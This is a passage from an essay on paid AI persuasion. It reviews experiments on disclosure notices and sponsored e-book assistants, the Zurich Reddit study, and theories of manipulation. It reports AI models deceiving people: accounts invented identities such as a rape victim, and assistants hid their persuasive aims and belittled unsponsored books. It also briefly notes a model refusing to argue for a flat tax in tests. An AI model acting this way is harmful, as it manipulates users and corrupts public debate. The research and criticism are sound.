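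The two research teams' findings differ on whether sounding certain helps. Schoenegger and colleagues found that words such as "absolutely" and "completely" partly explained Claude's lead. In Hackenburg and colleagues' newer experiments, the AI used fewer such words than people did and was still more persuasive. This suggests that a hired agent can succeed without even imitating conviction, so people can't count on listeners noticing that it has none.

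The AI was also more persuasive when the listener's own money was at stake. Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children each asked people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control chat, Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly wear off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Other experiments have found that chatbots can shift voters' preferences, and this fading gives campaigns a reason to buy conversations shortly before the vote.

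### What a listener can infer from the side someone takes

Persuaders in the quiz were assigned sides at random, so their support for an answer was not evidence that it was right. Advice from friends usually is some evidence, because people often speak up only when they believe what they are saying.

Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that the tram's fares will or won't cover its running costs, so her starting belief (her "prior") is 0.5. A neighbour who has looked into it argues that they will. He argues for a claim only when it has convinced him, which happens 80% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. She would therefore hear his argument in 80 of 100 cases where the claim is true and in 30 of 100 cases where it is false. So when she hears it, the probability that the claim is true is 80/110, or about 0.73.

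If a listener's prior for a claim is *p*, and the speaker argues for the claim with probability *t* when it is true and *f* when it is false, then hearing the speaker argue for it should move her belief to *pt*/[*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. For a given prior, this depends only on the ratio of *t* to *f*.

| Who argues that fares will cover the costs | If true | If false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
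| A neighbour who argues only when convinced | 80% | 30% | 0.73 |
| An agent that either side is equally likely to hire | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| A shopkeeper who wants the tram whatever it costs | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| An opponent of the tram who concedes the point | 10% | 1% | 0.91 |

The hired agent has no stake in the outcome and the shopkeeper has a large one, but neither gives the voter any evidence, because both would have said the same thing if the facts had been different. The shopkeeper's evenings on doorsteps show how much she wants the tram, but they are not evidence about fares. The opponent's concession is strong evidence because he would rarely make it if it weren't true. Loi's example of the conservative institute that supports a carbon tax relies on the same reasoning.

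An agent can pass on its sponsor's judgment without having any of its own. Its message could be worth as much as the neighbour's if the sponsor is a transport charity that pays for a campaign only after its own analysis has convinced it, but is worth as little as the shopkeeper's if the sponsor is the company that would build the line. The voter needs to know who is paying to judge what the message is worth.

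Apart from that, only evidence she can check should change her belief, and she still has to allow for how the agent chose it. Suppose there are ten independent forecasts of the tram's finances, each with a 60% chance of being favourable if fares will cover the costs and a 20% chance if they won't. A favourable forecast picked at random should raise her belief that fares will cover the costs from 0.5 to 0.75. But a hired agent will read all ten and cite a favourable one if it can find one. Even if fares won't cover the costs, it will find at least one 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so its citation should raise her belief only to about 0.53. She would learn far more from knowing how many of the ten were favourable, and an opponent would have good reason to tell her if only one was.

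In the quiz, talking to Claude made people more confident in their answers but no more accurate overall. A persuader was as likely to argue for the wrong answer as the right one, and the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. Across both cases, people who talked to Claude got about 69% right, compared with 70% for those who worked alone. Their average confidence was 78.9%, compared with 66.5% for people working alone.

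Quiz takers weren't allowed to look anything up, but people also seem bad at spotting false claims in longer conversations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. A sponsor whose agent makes many checkable claims can expect most listeners not to check them.

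### Why people take AI for a neutral source

A voter who thinks an AI just reports where the evidence points will treat the tram agent like the neighbour, and move to 0.73 when she should have stayed at 0.5. Several experiments suggest that many people start out with a similar assumption.

In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) showed people messages that argued against their views, changing only the stated source. The published version covers four experiments with 2,061 people. In one, everyone read the same message about universal healthcare, but some believed ChatGPT had written it and others believed an expert had. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the source as less biased (4.21 against 5.06), better informed, and less intent on persuading them (5.26 against 6.54).

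In another experiment, about vaccination, people were more willing to consider and share the opposing case when they thought it came from an AI model than from a social media influencer. A third, about gun control, compared an AI model with an advocacy group. Readers who believed the AI had written the message felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side, at 40.5 on a feeling thermometer, against 36.0 for those who believed the group had written it.

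The researchers had prepared every message to argue against the reader's position, but people saw less persuasive intent in the same words when they carried the AI label. The gun control experiment is especially relevant to persuasion for hire because an advocacy group can now use an AI model to write its messages. Readers would then be wrong to conclude that nobody was trying to persuade them just because an AI wrote the message.

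Lu and colleagues think AI could help reduce political hostility, since people may listen to an opposing argument from a machine when they would dismiss it from a political opponent. But Tormala warns in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* that the effect doesn't depend on whether the message is accurate, so it could help misinformation just as much.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which people saw algorithms as less self-interested than human decision-makers. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* suggests that people may also listen to a machine because they worry less about losing face when a computer corrects them.

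An AI label doesn't always help the persuader, though. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a person. In the quiz, about half of those with a human partner mistook the partner for an AI, and they followed the advice about as often as those who knew it came from a person. Lu and colleagues mostly measured how open people felt to a message, and have only preliminary evidence that the AI label changes minds.

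### A warning that the model is biased

If perceived neutrality helps an AI persuade, attacking its neutrality should make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* with 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation.

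Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 after the strongest one, which is 28% less. A milder warning without the photograph reduced the effect by 23%. Among people who had held the mistaken view strongly, 34.4% abandoned it completely without a warning and 22.1% did so after the strongest one.

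People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. The model was arguing for the position with expert support, so the warning left people more attached to their mistakes. Republicans and Democrats read opposite accusations of bias about the same model. A sponsor could therefore make a rival's AI agent less persuasive by calling it biased, whether or not the accusation is true.

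Almost three-quarters of the effect remained after all this. The model still had its arguments, and a good argument can persuade a reader who distrusts its source. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning was also about a general lean in the model, and didn't mention that the model had instructions to change people's minds.

### Saying that it is an AI, or saying what it is for

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared that kind of notice with one that reveals the purpose of the conversation, in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults in the week before the rule took effect.

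Each person chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, about one of 60 policies. The model argued for both left-leaning and right-leaning policies, though in tests it often refused to support a flat tax that would raise taxes on lower earners until the researchers softened the wording. It was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that persuasion was the goal. All participants learned that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

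A third of them saw no notice. Another third saw a card, and then a banner throughout the chat, identifying their partner as an AI. The rest saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". The warning also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and mentioned that the chatbot would try to hide its goal.

| Notice | Movement towards the campaign's side (0–100 scale) |
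|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "This is an AI" | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus its aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI notice made practically no difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without the notice, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. The fuller notice roughly halved the persuasive effect. People who saw it argued against the chatbot more in their heads and rated the chatbot as more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured tougher penalties for it.

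Everybody already knew a campaign was behind the chat. Knowing this apparently doesn't lead people to treat what a chatbot tells them as advocacy, at least not as much as a plain statement of its orders does. Johnson defended barristers by saying that everybody knows they are paid to argue, but that kind of general awareness doesn't seem to be enough for AI persuaders at the moment.

The fuller notice combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which had the effect. Some of the drop may have been a reaction to the instruction to conceal the goal, which an honest deployer wouldn't give. An agent that openly said "a campaign pays for me to argue for the tram" might lose less of its persuasive effect. The researchers also chose policies on which people had been easy to persuade. The warning might also lose force once people had seen it many times.

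A notice's usefulness depends on what the deployer puts in it, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They note that the EU's rules on political advertising require adverts to name their sponsors but don't cover chatbots. The card in their experiment revealed the aim without naming a particular sponsor. A voter would also need the name to tell the transport charity from the construction company.

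### Whether apparent neutrality misleads

An AI agent can mislead a voter about the campaign even when it truthfully says it has nothing to gain, much as Marshall's land near the track would have misled legislators about his reasons. Its lack of a stake would be a good reason to trust the message only if it had chosen its side after looking at the evidence, but the sponsor chose the side.

The harder case is an agent that makes no claim about itself. A canvasser who keeps quiet about her motives gains little, because most people assume that someone on their doorstep wants something. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that people make a more favourable assumption about an AI, even when it says nothing about its motives. A sponsor who knows this and doesn't correct it benefits from a mistake, even if every sentence the agent writes is accurate. A sponsor who also tells the agent to hide its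 goal, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, does more than leave the mistake uncorrected.

The people who most need to know who is behind an agent's messages are those who never think to ask, so disclosure is useful even if an honest agent would tell any voter who did. A second objection is that disclosure also weakens good arguments. The researchers estimated that the fuller notice reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, some of which presumably deserved support. Disclosure would also make a health agency's chatbot less persuasive when it corrected false beliefs about vaccines.

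That disadvantage is real, but human advocates such as canvassers and barristers already have it. Even with the notice, the AI persuader in the experiment moved people by 6.3 points. The case for disclosure is weaker when the side an agent argues depends on the evidence. If the health agency's chatbot would have argued the opposite had the trials found the opposite, a listener isn't making a mistake by trusting it.

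An AI assistant seems most neutral when people use it for everything else too. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built such an assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, during which their trust in it rose slightly. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some voters' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

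The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers gave another group a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The hidden approach failed largely because the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to the platform, 40% of the people in that group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. The rest averaged roughly three to five such conversations each, and the assistant had instructions to mention basic income only in passing. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether people resist a hidden persuader better than an open one once they are in a full conversation on the subject.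 The result does suggest that a sponsor who wants large effects has to start the conversation itself, as the tram agent does when it texts a voter. The start of the conversation is also the easiest time to say who is paying and what for.

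## The Reddit experiment in which AI accounts pretended to have a stake

An AI agent can mislead people by not disclosing its sponsor, but it can also lie about who is speaking. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran more than 30 AI accounts on Reddit. Many of the accounts claimed personal experience of the topics they argued about, and nobody told the people they argued with that the accounts were run by AI.

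The researchers used r/changemyview, a forum with nearly four million members where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that convince them to reconsider. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short account of the results, describes three versions of the researchers' system, one of which they assigned at random to each post. The generic version received only the post itself. The personalised version also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third was a GPT-4o model trained further on comments that had won deltas.

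In every version, the system drafted 16 replies and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised version | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic version | 17% | 12–23% |
| Version trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
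| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The 3% figure is easy to beat, since it covers replies from users in general, many of whom presumably wrote in a hurry. But the personalised version also did better than about 98% of experienced users who had already won at least 30 deltas. The guesses about each poster seem to have added almost nothing, because the gap between 18% and 17% could easily be due to chance. A delta also doesn't prove a lasting change of mind. People come to this forum to have their views challenged, and nobody checked later what they believed.

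Counts of the comments vary. The researchers say they commented on 1,061 posts, and they calculated the percentages from the 478 that nobody had since deleted. The archive the forum's moderators later released contains 1,532 comments, while The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* gives more than 1,700.

### The invented identities

The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the released archive and found that 42.9% of the comments claimed some identity in the first person. 64.7% appealed to personal experience, but only 3.9% claimed formal credentials. In one comment, the AI argued against what it called intellectual aristocracy, mentioned a job in tech and wrote "I've met construction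 workers who can break down complex social issues", although it had never met any.

By contrast, most human counter-arguments on the same forum make no appeal to authority, according to earlier studies that Jaidka and Ahmed cite. Those that do usually appeal to experience. The comparison is rough because the human comments came from other threads. Another limitation is that a language model did the labelling, although Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors.

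It is unclear whether anyone told the agents to invent these stories. At least some of the agents had instructions to disregard ethical implications. The tournament may also have favored invented stories, because if the judging model predicted that a survivor's story would persuade people, it would pick the draft that contained one.

We also don't know how much the invented biographies helped to persuade people, because the researchers didn't report a separate success rate for comments that used them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) gives indirect evidence from ordinary conversations between people and a language model. Participants whose opinions had shifted rated the model's use of personal stories persuasive 50% of the time and its logical appeals 34% of the time. The model had taken those stories from the participants themselves, so a model can use personal experience without inventing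 it.

No sponsor hired the Reddit accounts, and the researchers had no interest in which opinions won. But much like the tram agent, the accounts had no stake in the outcome. The forum requires every direct reply to challenge some part of the post, so the system argued against whatever view the poster held. In the researchers' example, a post supports higher pay for teachers in hard-to-staff subjects, and the reply begins by saying that this would make the shortage worse. If the poster had opposed higher pay, the system would have argued for it. A deployer could sell the same system to a sponsor just by limiting it to one side.

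### The complaint and the withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. A moderator answered that the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first, but that these researchers had not asked and had manipulated members, while others had only observed data. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything.

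The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission said it had given the lead researcher a formal warning. It declined to stop publication, saying the insights were important and the risks "minimal". Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and the company banned the accounts. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised again, withdrew their paper from publication and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

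The university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations the committee had made about this study.

The excuse that disclosure would have spoiled the study also deserves some suspicion when a version of it is used outside research. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that fully disclosing a chatbot's purpose halved the chatbot's effect, so any sponsor could say that disclosure would make the work unfeasible.

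### What experience adds to an argument

In May 1784, Samuel Johnson drew a useful distinction between argument and testimony. Boswell records that Sir James Johnston, a fellow guest at a party, said he ignored the arguments of lawyers before the House of Commons because they were paid to speak. "Nay, Sir, argument is argument," Johnson replied. He said that a good argument deserves attention whoever makes it, but you may disregard testimony if you know that somebody bought it. He borrowed an image from Francis Bacon, comparing argument to a crossbow, which shoots just as hard when a child fires it, and testimony to a longbow, whose force depends on the archer.

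Personal experience is testimony. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair tells the tram city's voters that the ramps on the number 14 bus keep failing. Her report is evidence about the buses, and probably evidence that nobody else has collected. It also shows that she will live with the result. If she recommends the tram and it turns out to be worse, she will be the one left at the stop, which gives her a reason to have thought about it carefully. (It also gives her a reason to exaggerate, as any stake does.)

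Invented testimony makes real testimony less persuasive, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that the ramps fail often or rarely. A real passenger would complain 70% of the time if they fail often and 10% of the time if they fail rarely, so her complaint should raise the voter's belief that they fail often from 0.5 to about 0.88. An agent with orders to complain would do so whatever the state of the ramps, so its complaint should leave that belief at 0.5. If the voter can't tell the two apart and thinks each equally likely to be writing, a complaint should raise the belief only to 0.61, so a truthful passenger loses most of her influence.

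Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, raised a similar worry about r/changemyview. She asked whether people would trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job without that trust. Strangers may now ask members who really have survived rape to prove it.

### Vouching for what one says

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas explains why a false persona is a different wrong from a bad argument. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he claims that anyone who speaks in order to reach an understanding vouches that what she says is true, that it is right by the norms she shares with her listener, and that she means it. A listener who doubts the truth or rightness of a statement can ask for reasons. But a speaker can't prove her sincerity by giving reasons, only by how she behaves afterwards.

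The fake trauma counsellor could never meet that test, because the account had no life outside the forum in which to act on or against what it had written. Posters who awarded it a delta were relying on the false assumption that someone had vouched for what it wrote.

A barrister gives no such guarantee, because the court knows her role. A tram agent that named its sponsor and its aim wouldn't give one either. It is doubtful whether a language model can mean what it says in Habermas's sense, but its sponsor can. A transport charity can publicly endorse the agent's claims, and voters can hold the charity accountable for them later.

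Sincerity also matters less for some claims than for others. In the debate experiments, models didn't need to believe their assigned answers to help human judges, because the judges could compare the arguments. The judges couldn't have assessed a claim of personal experience, such as "I was there", in the same way.

### Arguing without an interest

Many supporters of democracy hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed this as the principle of affected interests in *After the Revolution?* (1970), and Habermas held that a norm is valid only if all those affected could agree to it in discussion. Neither principle, read strictly, gives the tram agent a claim to take part, since no result can make it better or worse off.

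The principle gives affected people a right to be heard, but it doesn't require anyone else, including the agent, to keep quiet. If an engineer from another city came to a public meeting and explained why trams cost more than planners expect, few residents would object that she didn't live there, though they would object if she falsely claimed to take the number 14 every day.

People in public discussion rely on each other's claims of interest, so false ones are harmful even when the policy they support is a good one. Older theories of deliberative democracy, in which citizens decide by exchanging reasons, asked people to set aside self-interest and talk about the common good. Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues (2010), in *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*, argue for including self-interest, provided that fairness constrains it and nobody coerces anyone.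 They also count fully cooperative negotiation as a form of deliberation. People can hardly work out what is good for all of them if they don't know how each option would affect each of them.

Suppose the council settles the tram dispute by moving $2 million from evening buses to step-free stops because dozens of wheelchair users wrote saying they needed them. If an agent invented those people, evening passengers have lost bus service for the benefit of people who don't exist. The agent could honestly have reported the needs of real wheelchair users who had asked it to, as the agents in Anthis and colleagues' trial did for the people they interviewed. So an agent with no interests has no standing to claim any, but it can still offer arguments and pass on other people's interests.

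The visiting engineer, unlike a hired agent, can change her mind. If a resident shows her that her cost figures are out of date, she can say so and drop the point, while the sponsor has fixed the agent's conclusion in advance. That is a good reason for the agent to present itself as an advocate, though it applies equally to a human canvasser with a script.

A forum can also choose to admit only people, as a chess club can ban computers. The r/changemyview moderators had done so. Members have a stronger complaint on that ground than on the ground that the agents had no stake, because many human members also argue about matters that will never affect them.

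### Judging the words alone

One reader of Retraction Watch's report didn't understand the objections to the experiment. The reader wrote that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway, and that a comment has its effect through its words, whatever their source. Another reader, answering someone who had defended the research, wrote that your willingness to change your mind because of something you read online depends on a sense that you are talking to a person. An AI model's "single Black parent" might reflect the lives of actual single Black parents, or might be a mixture of stereotypes.

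Johnson's distinction between argument and testimony settles much of this disagreement. The argument that unequal pay would breed resentment among teachers is as good from a machine as from a head teacher, so a reader is wrong to reject it because of its author. The first reader is wrong about testimony, though, because a pseudonym hides a person's name without making her experience false.

Some arguments also depend on who makes them, even when every premise is true. In lectures in 1991, the philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the example of an argument that children should be with their parents, that a kidnapper won't return a child unless her parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. A family friend can make this argument, but the kidnapper can't decently do so, because he is the one who makes the second premise true. An AI agent can avoid this objection easily because it doesn't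 control whether the premises are true, but its sponsor may control that. If a construction company pays an agent to warn voters that 300 jobs will leave the city unless a measure passes, voters need to know that the company decides whether the jobs leave.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that people adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think, so a crowd of apparently independent voices persuades them beyond the merits of its arguments. The "wisdom of crowds" depends on people judging separately, but a hundred personas run by one operator reflect only that operator's judgment. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to look for fake independence and hidden coordination, and to leave the content of posts alone. They accept that AI tools might help people who lack the time or fluency to take part, provided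 the tools disclose that they are AI and impersonate nobody.

### Influencers who hide the payment

Human persuaders also pretend to be independent. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had likely been paid to promote a series of articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Most of the posts didn't mention payment, though one was labelled as an advertisement. Model Republic is connected to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies.

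The evidence linking the posts to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, is indirect. The posts contained shortened links that passed through a tracking address, and many links using that address led to pages whose URLs named Urban Legend as the source of the visit. *WIRED* had reported that Urban Legend pays for each click or action, and under the company's 2023 terms, creators earn fees for "Conversions", such as sign-ups or donations. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic found at least two dozen campaigns about AI that appear to be the company's work, and says the company seems to serve clients whose aims sometimes conflict.

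If that is right, the company's position is close to the tram deployer's, but the influencers may well believe what they post. An influencer paid by the click gains nothing if Nvidia sells more chips to China, but she gains if her followers open the link, so the pay works as a success fee for getting attention. Her followers will probably take the post as a sign that the article impressed her. The post is some evidence of that if she turns down jobs she disagrees with, but none if she takes every job. Followers who don't know she was paid have no reason to ask whether she turns any down.

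The practice isn't confined to one party. Fang, in *Is your favorite influencer's opinion bought and sold?* (2025), describes documents showing that more than 500 creators took part in a covert effort by Democratic donors to help Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election. American rules generally require influencers to disclose paid endorsements of products, but Fang found no equivalent rule for politics. Fang also describes an allegation that conservative influencers were offered money to oppose limits on buying sugary drinks with food stamps. After a reporter noticed that several prominent accounts had posted nearly identical messages, posts were removed and at least one influencer apologised publicly.

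An influencer may lose followers through that embarrassment, while an operator whose fake counsellor is exposed can start again with a fake nurse. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (2026) describes a network of over 400 apparent sockpuppets, accounts whose operators pose as other people. They seem to have promoted messages for various clients, lately on Nvidia's side of the argument over chip exports, while posing as a nurse's aide, a data scientist and a pencil-sketch artist. Nvidia said it was trying to find out who was behind them. A reader who trusts the nurse's aide is affected in much the same way whether a person or software writes the posts.

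The same complaints can come apart in messages about the tram:

| Message | False experience | False stake | Hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent posts "I use a wheelchair and the bus leaves me behind" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A real wheelchair user posts her honest view for secret pay | No | No | Yes |
| An agent lists the tram's benefits without saying who pays | No | No | Yes |
| An agent names the charity that pays and quotes a member, with her permission | No | No | No |

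Sponsors can also hire people to present scripts written by a model. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* describes Virelox, a company that made series of video channels for clients and paid spokespeople, whom it called "ghost creators", to front them. Because the spokespeople were human, viewers would not learn who had paid for the script under a rule that only required AI speakers to identify themselves.

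## The shopping assistant paid to favour certain products

A publisher that wants to sell more books can pay an actor to read a script, as Virelox's clients did, or pay to have its books favoured by the AI assistant that readers ask for recommendations. The complaints about standing and political equality have little force when someone is choosing a novel, so the remaining complaint is that the assistant wrongs the reader.

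In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one title each from a catalogue of 5,495. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the titles each reader saw, though no publisher had paid. Some readers used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles at the top. The others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b) and offered five books at a time, one of them sponsored.

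The table shows how often readers chose a sponsored book and how well they could tell which books the system had promoted. Each reader's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias, and the table gives the average.

| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
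| Assistant, sponsored title first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Readers who ignored sponsorship would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time. With the persuading assistant, 61.2% of readers chose one, so it changed the choices of at least 41 readers in every 100. Conversation alone had little effect, since the neutral assistant's result was not reliably different from the search page's. The five models were about equally persuasive, so the effect isn't specific to one company's product.

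The assistant in the third row was instructed never to mention sponsorship. The one in the last row was also instructed to avoid suspicion and keep its descriptions similar in length. This made it less persuasive, but readers still chose the sponsored book twice as often as expected by chance.

The selection rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The labels might reduce selection by as much as 15 points or not at all, and the researchers recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one. Still, the result is much less encouraging than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, where a notice quoting the chatbot's instructions halved the chatbot's effect. A "Sponsored" label identifies the promoted book but doesn't disclose that the assistant has undersold the other four.

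Underselling the other books seems to have been important. The persuading assistant wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and it was much more likely to add caveats to the others or describe them flatly. Those two tactics predicted a sponsored choice more strongly than any of the ways it praised the sponsored book. The researchers didn't assign tactics at random, so something else about some conversations may have led to both more caveats and more sponsored choices.

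### Whether the readers lost anything

After choosing, readers could keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuading models had created real conviction. A simpler explanation is that the software chose the sponsored title at random from five that matched the reader's request, so it was on average about as good as the rest. Real advertisers, however, might pay most to promote books they were having trouble selling.

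The researchers then told everyone which books the system had promoted and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, but by only 1.2 in the search group. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book after talking to a persuading assistant now preferred the dollar. The fall was just as large among participants who had seen the labels, which suggests that they hadn't learned from the labels what they learned from the debriefing.

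These readers weren't spending their own money, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. People buying a laptop would probably check more.

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, this is a nearly pure case of mercenary influence. The models gained nothing from any choice and would have praised a different book if it had been drawn instead, and no sponsor believed in the product. The assistant's praise was therefore as uninformative as a message from an agent that either side is equally likely to hire, and readers should have ignored it. Real sponsorship can be slightly more informative, because an advertiser has reason to bid more for the readers most likely to enjoy its book.

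Like Claude in the quiz, the assistant had no reason of its own to mislead anyone. It disparaged four books because it was instructed to make the fifth look better.

### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

One explanation is that this is wrong because most readers didn't notice it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who write about digital ethics, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can happen in plain sight. In one example, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York, so he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, though she may know exactly what he is doing.

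Klenk also objects that on this definition, the same act stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. In the e-book experiment, 22.3% of readers with the persuading assistant said they had noticed some bias. It would be odd to say the assistant manipulated only the rest of the group, since it had the same instructions for everyone. Governments that accept the definition may also teach the public to spot tricks when they should be restraining the people who use them.

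On Klenk's own account, influence is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

- It aims to make someone do, think or feel a particular thing.
- Whoever exerts it chooses the method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons she has to do, think or feel that thing.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, applies this to software by treating an aim as a function, which doesn't require a mind. Suppose a shop's website automatically tests several page designs and adopts the one that sells most. That design might make subscriptions hard to cancel, even though nobody at the shop meant to trick anyone. Klenk's theory counts this as manipulation, while a theory that requires an intention to trick people does not. His theory would also cover El and Zou's models, which learned from whichever pitches won.

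All five versions of the bookshop meet both conditions. Even on the search page, the sponsored titles were at the top to get readers to choose them, and their position was no evidence of whether readers would like the books. The neutral assistant had instructions to ignore sponsorship, so the manipulation was in the ranking and not in its words.

The two theories disagree most about the labelled assistant. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could say that the warning and labels turned it into ordinary advertising. Klenk would say that nothing important had changed, because the assistant still chose its words only for their effect. The transcripts support Klenk, as the labelled assistant used nearly the same tactics as the unlabelled one. But a defender of the hidden-influence view could answer that the label revealed the sponsorship but not the underselling.

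Klenk suggests testing for manipulation by comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. The experiment comes close to this. Without instructions to persuade, the same models described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same style, so the extra words and caveats came from the instructions, not the books. The test is imperfect because the neutral assistant had no instruction to explain why a reader might like each book.

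### A stake in the outcome and a concern for reasons

Klenk's indifference is about how a persuader chooses its methods, so it differs from having no stake in the outcome, and either can occur without the other.

| | Cares whether the listener sees good reasons | Chooses whatever works |
|---|---|---|
| Has a stake | A shopkeeper who wants the tram but shows her neighbour its full costs so that he can judge | The father who makes his daughter feel guilty |
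| Has no stake | A barrister who drops a point because it would only confuse the jury | The e-book assistant |

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, borrows a harder example from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician gives voters sound arguments only because she has worked out that they will win her the election, and she would use something else if it worked better. Klenk considers her manipulative, even though she has a large stake in the outcome and gives good reasons.

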